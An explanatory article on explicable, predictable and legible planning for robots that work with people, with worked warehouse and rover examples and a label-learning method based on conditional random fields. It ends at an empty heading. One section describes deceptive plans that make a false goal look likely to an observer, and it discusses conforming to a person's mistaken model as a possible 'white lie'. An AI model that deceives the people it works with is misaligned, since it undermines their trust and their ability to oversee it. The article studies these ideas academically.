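# Explicable planning in human-robot teams

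## Why a robot's best plan can look wrong to the people around it

In explicable planning, a robot chooses actions that match what the people it lives or works with expect, even when a more efficient course of action exists. It is part of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine works out which actions lead to a goal. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) illustrate the problem in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* with a robot that has to darken a room. The robot can adjust the window blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If it cannot easily move around, breaking the bulbs may well be its most efficient option. A person who does not know that the robot has trouble moving sees it break the bulbs instead of using a working light switch.

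The robot in this example works as designed, because no other plan has a lower total cost given the costs it plans with. Its plan looks wrong to the person because they have different costs in mind.

### How a planner finds the cheapest plan

In classical planning, the basic form of automated planning, every action has a known result. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe its parts as follows. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment; any fact missing from the set is false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a positive cost. The planner also receives an initial state and a goal. The goal lists only the facts that matter, so many different states can satisfy it.

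The robot can take action a in state s if the action's preconditions hold in that state, pre(a) ⊆ s. The action leads to the new state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) contains the facts that become false and add(a) the facts that become true. A plan π is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₖ. It is valid if it ends in a state that satisfies the goal, and its cost is the sum C(π) = C(a₁) + … + C(aₖ). A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

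In the dark room example, leaving out the blinds, the robot stands under the lamp and the switch is on the far wall. The action costs here are invented. Driving to the switch costs 8 because the robot has a damaged wheel. Pressing the switch costs 1 and has the precondition that the robot is at the switch. Breaking the bulb costs 3 and has the precondition that the robot is under the lamp. Both plans make the room dark, but using the switch costs 8 + 1 = 9 and breaking the bulb costs 3, so the planner returns the plan to break the bulb.

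### Two models of one robot

The robot plans with a model, written M^R, that consists of its actions and their preconditions, effects and costs. The person in the room has their own beliefs about what the robot can do and how much effort each action takes. These beliefs form the human's model of the robot, written M_h^R in the planning literature. The person does not know about the damaged wheel, so driving to the switch costs only 1 in M_h^R.

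| Model | Drive to the switch and press it | Break the bulb | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| M^R (the robot's own) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 3 | Break the bulb |
| M_h^R (the person's) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | Use the switch |

One wrong number is enough to make the optimal plan a surprise.

This account borrows from psychology the assumption that people expect a robot to follow the most efficient plan they can think of. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, rely on the "principle of rational action", which holds that observers expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, and they cite evidence that people expect the same of robots. The principle does not specify what a particular observer counts as efficient. A short path is a reasonable guess for an arm reaching towards a cup. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?*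 that the guess is harder for tasks that combine many kinds of action, because people's expectations can differ widely.

The designer could largely fix the bulb-breaking robot by correcting the costs in M^R to reflect the price of bulbs and the danger of broken glass. That doesn't help when the robot's model is accurate and the person's is not. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, its optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the tucking requirement overestimates the robot, expects only three steps and sees the tuck as pointless. People can also underestimate a robot. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and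 colleagues, 2016) describes an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves, which are optimal given its superior sensing and steering. A passenger who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities thinks it is being reckless.

The robot cannot avoid this problem by planning with M_h^R alone and doing whatever the person expects. For the Fetch, the three-step plan is valid in M_h^R, but the precondition for moving fails in M^R. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore treat the human's model only as a guide, since the plans it yields may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient. An explicable planner looks for a plan that works in M^R and stays close to one the person would expect from M_h^R, even if that plan is somewhat less efficient.

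### Where the idea came from

Robot planners that take people into account are older than explicable planning. Alami, Clodic and colleagues proposed planners that would consider human abilities and the constraints that come with human presence (*Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*, 2006). Cirillo, Karlsson and Saffiotti built one such planner and tested it on a robotic vacuum cleaner (*A Human-Aware Robot Task Planner*, 2009). The planner receives several guesses, each with a probability, about what the person at home will do next, such as watch television and then eat dinner. It then schedules the cleaning so that the robot and the person are never in the same room.

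A robot's model of the human, called M^H in the literature, covers what people can do, what they want and what they are about to do, but not what they think of the robot. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner skips a dirty room to save its battery. With M^H alone, its planner could keep it out of everybody's way but could not detect that skipping the room looks like a fault. For that it needs M_h^R, a model of the robot as the person sees it, which Zhang and colleagues describe as modelling "one level deeper". In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) assigns M^H to proactive help and M_h^R to behaviour that people can make sense of.

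A second line of earlier work dealt with movement. Dragan and Srinivasa had mathematically defined predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects for a known goal, and legible motion, which reveals the goal quickly. Zhang and colleagues argued that motion was too narrow a basis because two task plans can involve exactly the same movements and still mean very different things to an onlooker. Their 2015 paper was, as far as they knew, the first to model explicability for task planning. It came out of Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan lab at Arizona State University, where a project funded by the US Office of Naval Research had prompted interest in human-machine teams. Much of the later literature comes from the same lab and its former members, so evidence from elsewhere deserves extra weight.

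### Observers, supervisors and teammates

In the usual setting, the person knows the robot's goal, often because they assigned it. Chakraborti and colleagues include this condition in their definition of explicability, which measures how close a plan is to the observer's expectations "given a known goal". The person is unsure only about how the robot will pursue that goal. The possible effects of a surprise depend on the person's role.

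The simplest role for a person is observer. Zhang and colleagues had a robot build towers of blocks on a table to represent a factory where people and robots work side by side on separate jobs. The blocks look identical to a person, but the robot can tell heavy ones from light ones by their markers. Lifting a heavy block takes the robot more effort, so it may move several light blocks even when moving a single heavy one would be quicker. The person's own work does not depend on the tower, so a strange plan can at most distract them.

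Kambhampati describes a search-and-rescue mission with a robot inside a damaged building and a human commander elsewhere. Both start with the same map, but the robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest route, which the commander still expects it to take. The robot can clear the debris and take that route, or take the best open route and tell the commander why.

*Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) covers the case where the person is a teammate, whose own actions depend on what the robot does next. The robot makes a joint plan using its own model and an estimate of the human's. The human also anticipates a joint plan, using an accurate model of themselves and a possibly inaccurate model of the robot. The two plans can differ in the actions they assign to the robot or the human, and the robot has to replan when the person departs from its prediction. A false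 expectation can lead the person to do the wrong thing, which is more serious than being puzzled. However, most of the methods that Sreedharan and colleagues present assume a human who only watches, and results obtained with observers may not hold for teammates.

### The argument for explicable planning

The case for making robots plan this way rests on four premises, which the following sections test:

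1. People judge a robot by a model that differs from the robot's own.
2. The resulting surprises harm the team, through extra workload, needless intervention and lost trust.
3. The robot can estimate what people expect.
4. Conforming costs less than the surprise would, and less than other remedies.

The case for choosing a less efficient plan because people expect it depends on four assumptions. The first is that people have inaccurate models of the robot, since otherwise they would already expect the optimal plan. The second is that surprises do harm, since otherwise the robot gives up efficiency for nothing. The third is that the robot can predict what people expect. If it misjudges this, its less efficient plan surprises them anyway. The fourth is that a short message would not clear up the confusion at once. If it would, there is little reason to choose the less efficient plan.

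The easiest of these claims to accept is that people's models differ from the robot's. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people infer a robot's abilities from its appearance quickly and largely automatically, before it has done anything. Some people also attribute feelings to robots. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorted the explanations people expect from robots, and one category referred to the robot's feelings, such as being fed up with staying indoors. Experience with a robot does not reliably correct people's models of it. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot with a learned policy may improve while its user still pictures it as it was in the first demonstration.

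In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a badly designed robot teammate can add to people's mental workload, which leads to lost awareness of the team's situation, poor coordination, badly calibrated trust, slow decisions and even safety risks. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) attributes lost awareness and lost trust to "any inconsistency" between the robot's behaviour and what people expect of it. The loss of trust would then lead to needless intervention because, according to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who trust a robot too little may disengage or supervise it more than necessary.

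These mechanisms are plausible, but the planning papers mostly offer them as motivation rather than testing them. In their blocks experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked people to label the robot's actions and rate how comprehensible each plan was, but did not measure workload, intervention or trust. A drop in reported trust is weak evidence that people will intervene more. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less trustworthy but still carried out its irreversible requests.

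People's expectations are hard to estimate because M_h^R exists only in their heads. Kulkarni and colleagues observe that factories, mission planning and households often have norms or protocols for how a task should go, and a designer can build M_h^R from those. In the rescue mission, the shared map serves the same purpose. Elsewhere the robot has to learn M_h^R from people's reactions, and Chakraborti and colleagues call acquiring such models perhaps the hardest challenge in the field. Feedback from a crowd may describe the average person but fit the individual in the room badly, a concern Chakraborti and colleagues raise about methods from their own group and others. Expectations may also change while the robot is working, whereas the early methods treat them as fixed.

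The premise about how much effort each option takes is the one most likely to fail from case to case. In the rescue mission, conforming means shifting rubble and explaining means sending a one-line message, so explaining seems to take far less effort. The message also corrects the commander's map for the rest of the mission, while a robot that quietly clears the route may leave the commander's false belief in place. The comparison changes if the person is too busy to read messages, or if the models differ in so many ways that explaining takes longer than the detour. Conforming uses the robot's time and energy, while explaining uses the person's attention, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The balance may also change over time. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people who work with the same robot for long periods to come to trust it and to need less help interpreting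 what it does, in which case conforming would help most with newcomers.

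## Explicable, predictable and legible plans

Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour help observers who lack different kinds of information. Explicable behaviour matches the expectations of an observer such as the commander in the rescue mission, who knows where the robot is heading but has an outdated map. Predictable behaviour lets an observer tell what the robot will do next. This helps someone who shares a workbench with a robot arm, who may know exactly what the arm can do and which cup it is about to pick up, but not from which side it will reach. Legible behaviour shows which goal the robot has, which helps a visitor who may not know which cup the arm is reaching for.

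A small invented example, similar to the grids in Chakraborti and colleagues' survey, shows how these ideas differ. A delivery robot stands on a warehouse floor divided into squares. Each move takes it one square north, south, east or west and costs 1. Its trip ends when it enters a delivery bay. Bay A is three squares north and one square east of the robot. A one-way tunnel under the floor leads only from the robot's starting square to bay A, and driving through it costs 6. The person watching knows all of this, so M^R and M_h^R are identical.

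### Four routes to a known goal

Suppose first that the person has sent the robot to bay A. The shortest plans have four moves, three north and one east. There are four such plans because the robot can move east at the start or after its first, second or third move north.

To score a plan π for explicability, Sreedharan and colleagues measure its distance D from every plan that the person expects and keep the smallest:

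E(π) = −min D(π, π′), where π′ ranges over the expected plans.

They leave the scale open, since any score that rises as this distance shrinks ranks the plans in the same order. Kulkarni and colleagues take the expected plans to be the lowest-cost plans in M_h^R, which are the four routes in the warehouse example. D can compare the actions or states of two plans, but the difference in cost is enough here. Each of the four routes is an expected plan, so its distance is 0 and it gets the highest possible score, 0. The tunnel costs 2 more than an expected plan, so it scores −2.

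Expecting a plan is different from wanting it. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that does not vacuum while people are asleep. A resident may not want vacuuming at night, or may not expect anyone to build a robot that vacuums at odd hours. A planner might handle both cases the same way. But when an experimenter asks people which actions they expected, they may instead say which actions they would have liked.

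A person who would find none of the four routes surprising still cannot tell which one the robot will take. Predictability is about this remaining doubt. Sreedharan and colleagues define it for a plan prefix, meaning the actions that the robot has taken so far:

P(prefix) = 1 / (number of possible completions in the person's model).

In the warehouse, only the shortest ways to finish the trip from the robot's current square count as completions. If the robot moves north first, it still has to make two moves north and one east, in any order, so there are three completions and the score is 1/3. If it moves east first, it can only go north three times, so the score is 1. Both first moves belong to perfectly explicable plans, which supports the survey's claim that an explicable plan can be unpredictable. Here the robot can remove the uncertainty about its route by turning east early, without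 lengthening the trip.

Counting completions treats them all as equally likely. If the person thinks robots of this kind turn as late as possible, a better measure is the probability the person assigns to the completion the robot will carry out. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) define predictability this way in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*.

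Predictability matters only while the robot is still carrying out its plan. People can also judge the explicability of a finished plan, and their judgment of an unfinished one can change with the next action. The robot's first move east keeps it on an expected route to A, but its second does not. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers, but the last one lowers the explicability score of the whole plan.

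### A second goal and a detour

Now suppose that someone else sent the robot, and the person watching knows only that it is going either to bay A or to bay B, which lies four squares north and two squares east of the start. Legibility is the probability that this person assigns to the true goal after seeing the prefix. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) bases its definitions on two inferences an observer can make, from a known goal to the movement and from an observed movement to the goal. A later paper by Dragan and Srinivasa uses the example of making coffee. People who want coffee will probably pour beans into a grinder, and people who are pouring beans into a grinder probably want coffee.

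Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer compares the possible goals by asking how efficient the movement so far would be for each. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the probability of a goal G is

P(G | prefix) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from Q to G − cheapest cost from S to G]).

The bracketed term is the extra cost that the prefix has added to a trip to G. P(G) is the probability the person assigned to G before the robot moved, which here is 1/2 for each bay.

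On the open floor, this inference doesn't tell the person which bay the robot is heading for. Every square that the robot can cross on a lowest-cost route to A also lies on a lowest-cost route to B. The extra cost is 0 for both bays, so the probability of A stays at 0.5 until the robot enters A. If the robot takes the tunnel, it can't reach B, so the probability of A is 1 from the start. The tunnel plan is therefore legible, but it is also inexplicable, because the person now knows that the robot is going to A and can see that it chose a route with a cost of 6 over one with a cost of 4.

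Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole trajectory by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on early moments. For example, the weight at time t could be T − t in a trip that lasts T. Counting from the first move, every optimal route to A scores 0.5 and the tunnel scores 1. The table compares the robot's options, including a pointless first move south. A move's explicability score is the score of the optimal complete plan that starts with that move.

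| First move | Explicability | Predictability after the move | Probability of A after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| East | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Into the tunnel | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| South | −2 | 1/5 | 0.5 |

The tunnel and the move south are equally inexplicable, but the person knows both the robot's goal and its route once it is in the tunnel, and neither after it moves south.

The results also depend on where the second goal is. If B were three squares south of the start, a first move north would add 2 to the cost of a trip to B and nothing to the cost of a trip to A. The probability of A would rise to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The person would be fairly sure of the goal but still face three possible routes, so the move would be legible without being very predictable. If B were four squares due north, an immediate turn east would also raise the probability of A to 0.88,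 and that move would be explicable and predictable too. Expected movement reveals its purpose only if no other goal would explain the movement equally well, though Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that cases like this are why people tend to assume it always does.

A weakness of the legibility score is that it allows for no explanation except A and B. Even if the tunnel were sixty squares long, the probability of A would still be 1, though real observers might conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else entirely. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that maximising legibility can make a robot's motion arbitrarily unpredictable in some cases. The remedy is to limit the plan's cost, C ≤ β. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports studies with novices in which legibility rose within such a limit and people became less confident about the robot's intent outside it.

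Sreedharan and colleagues found the same difficulty with task plans in a 2020 paper. They showed people an office grid in which a robot might fetch coffee or mail. The robot could not move backwards or revisit a square, so a long detour put the mail out of reach and, by the usual calculation, proved that the goal was coffee. The researchers also told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and drew a plant and a bin in the office. Of the 30 people who saw the detour and whose answers were counted, 27 said that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw an explicable route instead, 28 correctly named coffee.

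The plant and the bin gave people another way to explain the detour, so the result does not apply where the listed goals really are the only possible ones. It also comes from only one map of each kind. But most rooms contain objects that a planner has not listed as goals, and in those rooms a detour probably has to remain fairly sensible to work as a signal. The paper's solution is to include the possibility that the person does not understand the robot at all, which lowers the legibility of very roundabout plans.

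### One word for several ideas

The meaning of "predictability" has changed, which makes this literature harder to read. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion predictable when it matches expectations, and they score it as exp(−C), where C is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low. This is the same idea as explicability. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the overlap when they write that work on the explicability of motion "goes under the name of predictability".

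The two meanings are easy to confuse because they often give the same result. A hand that reaches for a cup across an empty table has only one shortest path, so the expected path is also the only likely completion. In the warehouse, the tunnel is about seven times less predictable than any route across the floor by the exp(−C) score (e⁻⁶ against e⁻⁴), but perfectly predictable by the number of completions once the robot is inside.

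In 2015, Zhang and colleagues used "predictability" in yet another sense, to mean how easily a person can guess the robot's next task from the tasks it has already done. In one of their examples, a rover collects resources, stores them and makes observations, and a person who has watched it collect a resource may guess that it will store it next. They write that legibility in research on motion "is analogous to predictability in ours". The comparison makes some sense if the next task counts as a small goal that the person infers from the robot's actions. Still, one paper from the Arizona State group pairs predictability with legibility, while another pairs it with explicability.

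Chakraborti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later called the 2015 usage "somewhat confusing". They also objected to the earlier paper's measure of explicability, which was whether people could say what task each action served. People may be able to name the purpose of every action in a plan they did not expect.

The meaning of "legibility" has varied less. Dragan and Srinivasa mention an earlier definition that required legible motion both to express the robot's intention and to match expectations. In task planning, some researchers call legible plans "transparent", and others use "plan legibility" for what most now call predictability. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues widen legibility to cover anything about the robot's model that the person is unsure of, most commonly the goal.

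### Ordering the terms by what the observer knows

The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues sorts these terms by comparing the robot's planning problem with the observer's understanding of it. The terms differ mainly in whether the observer knows the robot's goal and, if so, what else is unclear. The same scheme covers work on hiding a robot's intentions, because that work uses the same calculations with the opposite aim.

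| Term | What the observer knows about the goal | What the observer lacks | What the robot looks for | Reverse aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The goal | An accurate model of the robot | A plan that also makes sense in the observer's model | None listed |
| Predictability | The goal | The choice of plan | A prefix with few completions | Plan obfuscation, with as many completions as possible |
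| Legibility | A set of possible goals | The true goal | A prefix that fits few goals | Goal obfuscation, with as many goals as possible |

A plan can be explicable without being predictable or legible. In the warehouse, the two models are identical, so the robot's optimal plan is automatically explicable, but the person may still not know its route or goal. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore expect legible and predictable behaviour to remain useful for coordination even after people have got used to a robot's quirks.

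In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues group explicable and predictable planning together, since both take the person's current model as it is, while legible planning changes what the person believes. On this view, a legible detour has more in common with a spoken explanation than with an explicable plan.

The survey also covers how well the observer can reason. Some planners are designed for an observer who considers only optimal plans. After two moves east, this observer would rule out bay A. Other planners are designed for an observer who drops a goal only when the robot can no longer reach it. This observer would rule out nothing while the robot stays on the open floor. Neither seems a good description of a person. Chakraborti and colleagues found surprisingly little research on the limits of human planning, apart from models in which people expect slightly inefficient behaviour with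 a lower probability.

Besides saying that explicable plans can be unpredictable, the survey makes two claims that can be tested on the warehouse example. One is that a plan can be predictable while the robot is carrying it out and still be inexplicable as a whole. The tunnel is such a plan, but only if the person counts the optimal ways to finish from the robot's current position. If the person counts only completions that make the entire trip optimal, the tunnel has none and the score would be 1/0. The survey is inconsistent on this point. Its formal definition describes predictability as explicability plus a small number of completions, which would make every predictable plan explicable, but its text and grid example contradict this. Counting from the robot's current position fits the text better and also gives sensible scores for a robot that has made a strange first move.

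The other claim is that, before the robot moves, a predictable plan must be explicable. This holds in the warehouse, where a person who expects an optimal plan would not guess the tunnel. However, the four routes across the floor are not very predictable at that stage either, since the person has only a one in four chance of guessing the right one. If bay A were straight ahead, there would be a single optimal route, both explicable and predictable from the start.

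### Hiding the goal or the plan

If a thief is watching the warehouse, its owner may prefer a robot that reveals neither its goal nor its route. Every optimal route to A hides the choice between the two bays until the last move, so the robot can conceal its goal without a detour. If it first moves north, an observer also can't yet tell which route it will take. A first move east hides the goal equally well but reveals the whole route to anyone who already knows that the robot is going to A. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that hiding a goal does not necessarily hide the plan, or vice versa.

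A thief who got hold of the planning program could run it once for each bay and see which run matches the robot's behaviour. The survey calls a planner "secure" only if it defeats this trick by producing the same observations whichever candidate goal is the real one. Three moves north would pass this test because a shortest route to either bay can begin with them. The rest of the trip would fail unless it were out of the thief's sight.

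A deceptive plan goes further and makes a false goal look more likely than the true one. If the robot first moves two squares east, the probability the observer assigns to B rises to 0.88 before the robot turns back towards A. The whole trip costs 6, the same as the tunnel route, but has the opposite effect on the observer.

Explicable planning can come close to deception as well. When a robot conforms to a mistaken M_h^R, the person who holds that model gains confidence in it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their Bayesian paper that this may count as a white lie, because it only serves to ease the interaction. They also describe a stricter version in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to the person's expectations. That robot would at most lie by omission, but it could not meet the person's expectations in the cases that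 motivated explicable planning, where every optimal plan looks wrong.

### Recent work on legible plans

Researchers who plan robot motion still use the 2013 vocabulary. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), the most predictable path is the most efficient one from the start to a known goal, and legibility is again the weighted average probability of the true goal. When two targets are side by side, a straight reach to one is predictable but ambiguous. Curving away from the other target early makes the motion legible but lengthens the path. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which covers motion that is legible or deliberately illegible to several observers, lists "explicability", "predictability" and "transparency" among the terms researchers use for legibility and similar problems. Readers therefore have to check how each paper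 defines these terms.

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) show how to find legible task plans without building a special planner. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method translates each plan into the form the observer would see, estimates the probability the observer would assign to the true goal after every action, and averages these probabilities. It then subtracts a penalty, γ, for each unit of plan length and keeps the plan with the highest score.

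To estimate the probability of a goal, Persiani and Hellström divide the lowest cost of reaching it by the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the observed actions. The closer this ratio is to 1, the more probable the goal. The same detour lowers the ratio less on a longer trip. If the warehouse robot begins by moving south, the ratio is 4/6 for bay A and 6/8 for bay B, so B becomes slightly more probable. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula leaves the bays equally probable, because the move adds 2 to the cost of both trips. Neither paper shows which formula is closer to how people judge detours.

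Persiani and Hellström also account for the gap between models that explicable planning addresses. Some earlier legible planners assumed that the robot and the observer shared a single model. Their robot instead evaluates its plans in an estimate of the observer's model of it, which corresponds to M_h^R. In their example, another rescue mission, a commander believes that the building is free of obstacles and that the robot might be heading for any of its rooms. The robot drives over some obstacles to stay away from rooms other than its goal. This makes its goal clearer on the commander's map but adds a plan cost that the map does not show.

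The method raised legibility in most of the nine standard planning problems tested, but often made the plans much longer. With no penalty on length and 200 candidate plans, the chosen plans scored on average 1.54 times as high for legibility as the optimal plans and were 2.09 times as long. A penalty of 0.01 reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a penalty of 0.1 almost eliminated both the gain in legibility and the extra length.

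Results varied widely between problems. When the simulated observer saw every action in full and there was no penalty, legible plans for stacking blocks scored 2.44 times as high and were more than six times as long, but the method found no improvement in a problem about computer intrusions. Persiani and Hellström attribute the longest plans to loops of actions that the robot can repeat to raise its score. All of these scores come from the simulated observer, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. A person who watched a robot repeat the same actions might well decide, like the participants in the office study, that it was doing something else.

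## Learning from people which actions make sense to them

Persiani and Hellström's legible planner needs an estimate of the observer's model to score plans. Zhang and colleagues devised a method for explicable planning that does not. People watch a robot and say which task each of its actions seems to serve. A statistical model learns to reproduce their answers, and the planner uses it to predict how people would interpret plans the robot has not yet carried out.

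The planner looks for the plan π with the lowest value of

C(π) + α · D(π, π′),

where C is the cost in M^R and D the distance from the expected plan π′. The trade-off weight α sets how much extra cost the robot accepts for one unit less distance. A robot that knew M_h^R could work out π′ and measure the distance directly, as some later methods do. Zhang and colleagues assume that M_h^R is hidden and may differ from M^R in any way, so they replace D with a number computed from the labels people would give to π. The expected plan π′ then drops out of the calculation.

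Labels also give the robot different information than people's demonstrations of how to do a task. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues point out in *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning* that people may expect a robot to behave differently from how they would themselves. For example, a person who always takes the stairs would still expect a robot on wheels to take the lift.

### Labels and scores

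The method rests on a finding from psychology that people tend to interpret a series of actions as work towards some task. Someone who sees a robot arm reach out, close its gripper and rise sees it picking up a cup. For each domain, the designer lists the tasks that people might recognise. A person then labels each action with the tasks it seems to serve. A label can contain several tasks or none, and an empty label marks the action as inexplicable. The explicability score is the share of actions with a label:

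θ(π) = (number of actions with a non-empty label) / (number of actions in π).

This score rises as a plan makes more sense, but the planner's distance should fall. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using 1 − θ, the share of actions with an empty label. Suppose one plan has a cost of 20 and people would label three quarters of its actions, while another has a cost of 22 and they would label all of them. With the distance weighted by α, the totals are 20 + 0.25α and 22, so the robot chooses the second plan if α is greater than 8.

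For predictability, people give each action a second label: the task they expect next. The score is the share of actions at which a person recognises one current task and correctly predicts the next. The start of the plan counts as an action for this score, and during the last task the correct prediction is that nothing follows. An action that makes no sense to people lowers both the explicability and predictability scores.

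### A rover's plan, action by action

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the labels with a rover on a grid of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. The rover starts on square 5, with resources on squares 4 and 2 and an empty storage area on square 3. It has to put a resource into storage and observe two marked squares, one of which is square 0. The possible tasks are Collect, Store and Observe. The tasks don't specify which resource the rover collects, because the person may not care.

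The person labels each action as it happens, without knowing what comes later.

| Action | Current task | Expected next task | The person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on square 5 | Start | Collect | There is a resource on the next square |
| 1. Drive from 5 to 4 | Collect | Store | The rover is going to the resource, and the storage area is close to it |
| 2. Load the resource | Collect | Store | This is what the person expected |
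| 3. Drive from 4 to 1 | Observe | Store | This is a surprise, but the rover may be on its way to observe square 0 |
| 4. Drive back from 1 to 4 | None | None | The rover seems to be going back and forth for no reason |

Three of the four actions have a label, so the explicability score up to this point is 3/4. The predictability score is 1/5, because only the prediction made at the start was correct. After the first two actions the person expected the rover to store the resource, but it then did something that looked like observing. At action 3 the person expected storage again, but the next action served no task they could recognise.

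Action 3 counts as fully explicable even though it surprised the person, which is the weakness that Chakraborti and colleagues objected to.

### How a conditional random field predicts labels

To score a new plan, the robot has to predict the labels that people would give it. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) describes a similar problem for programs that mark names in text. "New York" is a location, but in "New York Times" it is part of an organisation's name, which a program that labels each word separately will miss. The label for a robot's action also depends on the actions around it, since driving from square 4 to square 1 could be part of collecting, observing or no task at all.

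A conditional random field, or CRF, assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels at once. In the simplest kind, a linear chain, each label is linked directly only to the labels next to it. If x stands for what the program can observe and y for a sequence of labels, then

p(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · ∏ₜ exp( Σₖ wₖ fₖ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) ).

Each feature fₖ is a test on the current label, the previous label and the observations at step t. It usually equals 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. The weight wₖ sets how strongly a success counts for or against the sequence. Z(x) is the sum of the products for all possible sequences, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the labels people gave.

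In an example with invented weights, the rover has just loaded a resource. This action is labeled Collect, and the next can only be labeled Store or Observe. One feature, with weight 2, applies whenever Store follows Collect. Another, with weight 3, applies when the label is Observe and the rover is on square 1, beside a square it has to observe. If the rover drives to square 1, the probability of Observe is e³/(e² + e³), or about 0.73. If it drives to the storage area, only the Store feature applies, and the probability of Store is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

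With three tasks and the empty label, a plan of 20 actions has 4²⁰ possible label sequences, more than a trillion. A standard algorithm computes Z(x) without listing them all.

Zhang and colleagues also considered hidden Markov models, an older way to label sequences. These models must model how likely each observation is, and they assume that each observation depends only on the label at the same step. A CRF takes the observations as given, so a designer can add features that overlap or depend on one another, such as an action and the state it leads to.

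The features in their experiments were the description of each action and the facts that hold after it. For the rover's first action, these include the action itself (navigating), the rover's new position (square 4), and the locations of the resources and the storage area. An earlier version of the work, *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots* (Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati, 2015), proposed two more kinds of feature. One describes the robot's motion, because people may see a robot crossing a river as swimming or pedalling depending on how it moves. The other describes the robot's relation to the person, such as how far away the person is and what they are doing. Sensors could record such details for the training examples, but during planning the robot would have to estimate them.

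In a linear chain, an action far back in the plan has no direct influence on the current label, although some history survives in the state, such as the fact that the rover is carrying something. Gong and Zhang, in *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, observe that people also change their minds about earlier actions. A person who has asked for coffee may be confused when the robot drives to a locker in the living room, but understand once it returns with the coffee maker. Gong and Zhang use a "skip-chain" CRF, which adds links between distant actions, and train it on both the original and the revised labels. But they generated these labels with a rule, and their test with people is only indirect evidence that the predicted labels were right, because it measured whether messages chosen with the model's help reduced the number of actions that seemed questionable.

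The rest of the method does not depend on CRFs. Sreedharan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks and transformers as other ways to learn the labels.

### From predicted labels to a plan

The simplest use of the trained model is to choose among finished plans. The robot generates a set of candidates, such as all plans whose cost is within some limit of the optimum. The model labels each candidate, and the robot picks one with a high score. This works only if the set contains an explicable plan.

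Zhang and colleagues therefore also built the predicted labels into the search of FastForward, or FF, a widely used planner. FF judges a state by solving an easier version of the remaining problem, in which actions never make any fact false. In this version, a rover that drives from square 5 to square 4 counts as being on both. The solution, called a relaxed plan, may be impossible to carry out, but its length is a quick estimate of how much work remains. With labels, the search runs as follows:

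1. The planner finds every state that the robot can reach with one more action.
2. For each of these states, it computes a relaxed plan to the goal.
3. It joins the actions taken so far to the relaxed plan, and the CRF labels the result. For the relaxed part the CRF uses only the descriptions of the actions, because the states along the way are unreliable.
4. It combines the predicted scores with the estimate of the remaining cost into a single value, where lower is better.
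5. If the best new value is lower than any earlier one, the planner moves to that state and discards the alternatives. Otherwise it keeps all the new states for later.

The search stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, so it is fast but does not guarantee the lowest value of C(π) + α(1 − θ).

Zhang and colleagues leave open how to combine the values in step 4. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* applies the labels to joint plans of a robot and a person, and gives a formula that simplifies to r(1 + u), where r is the length of the relaxed plan and u is the number of inexplicable actions, meaning those without a label. A state with five steps to go and two inexplicable actions gets 15, while one with twelve steps to go and none gets 12, so the formula favours the longer way.

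### Tests with a simulated rover

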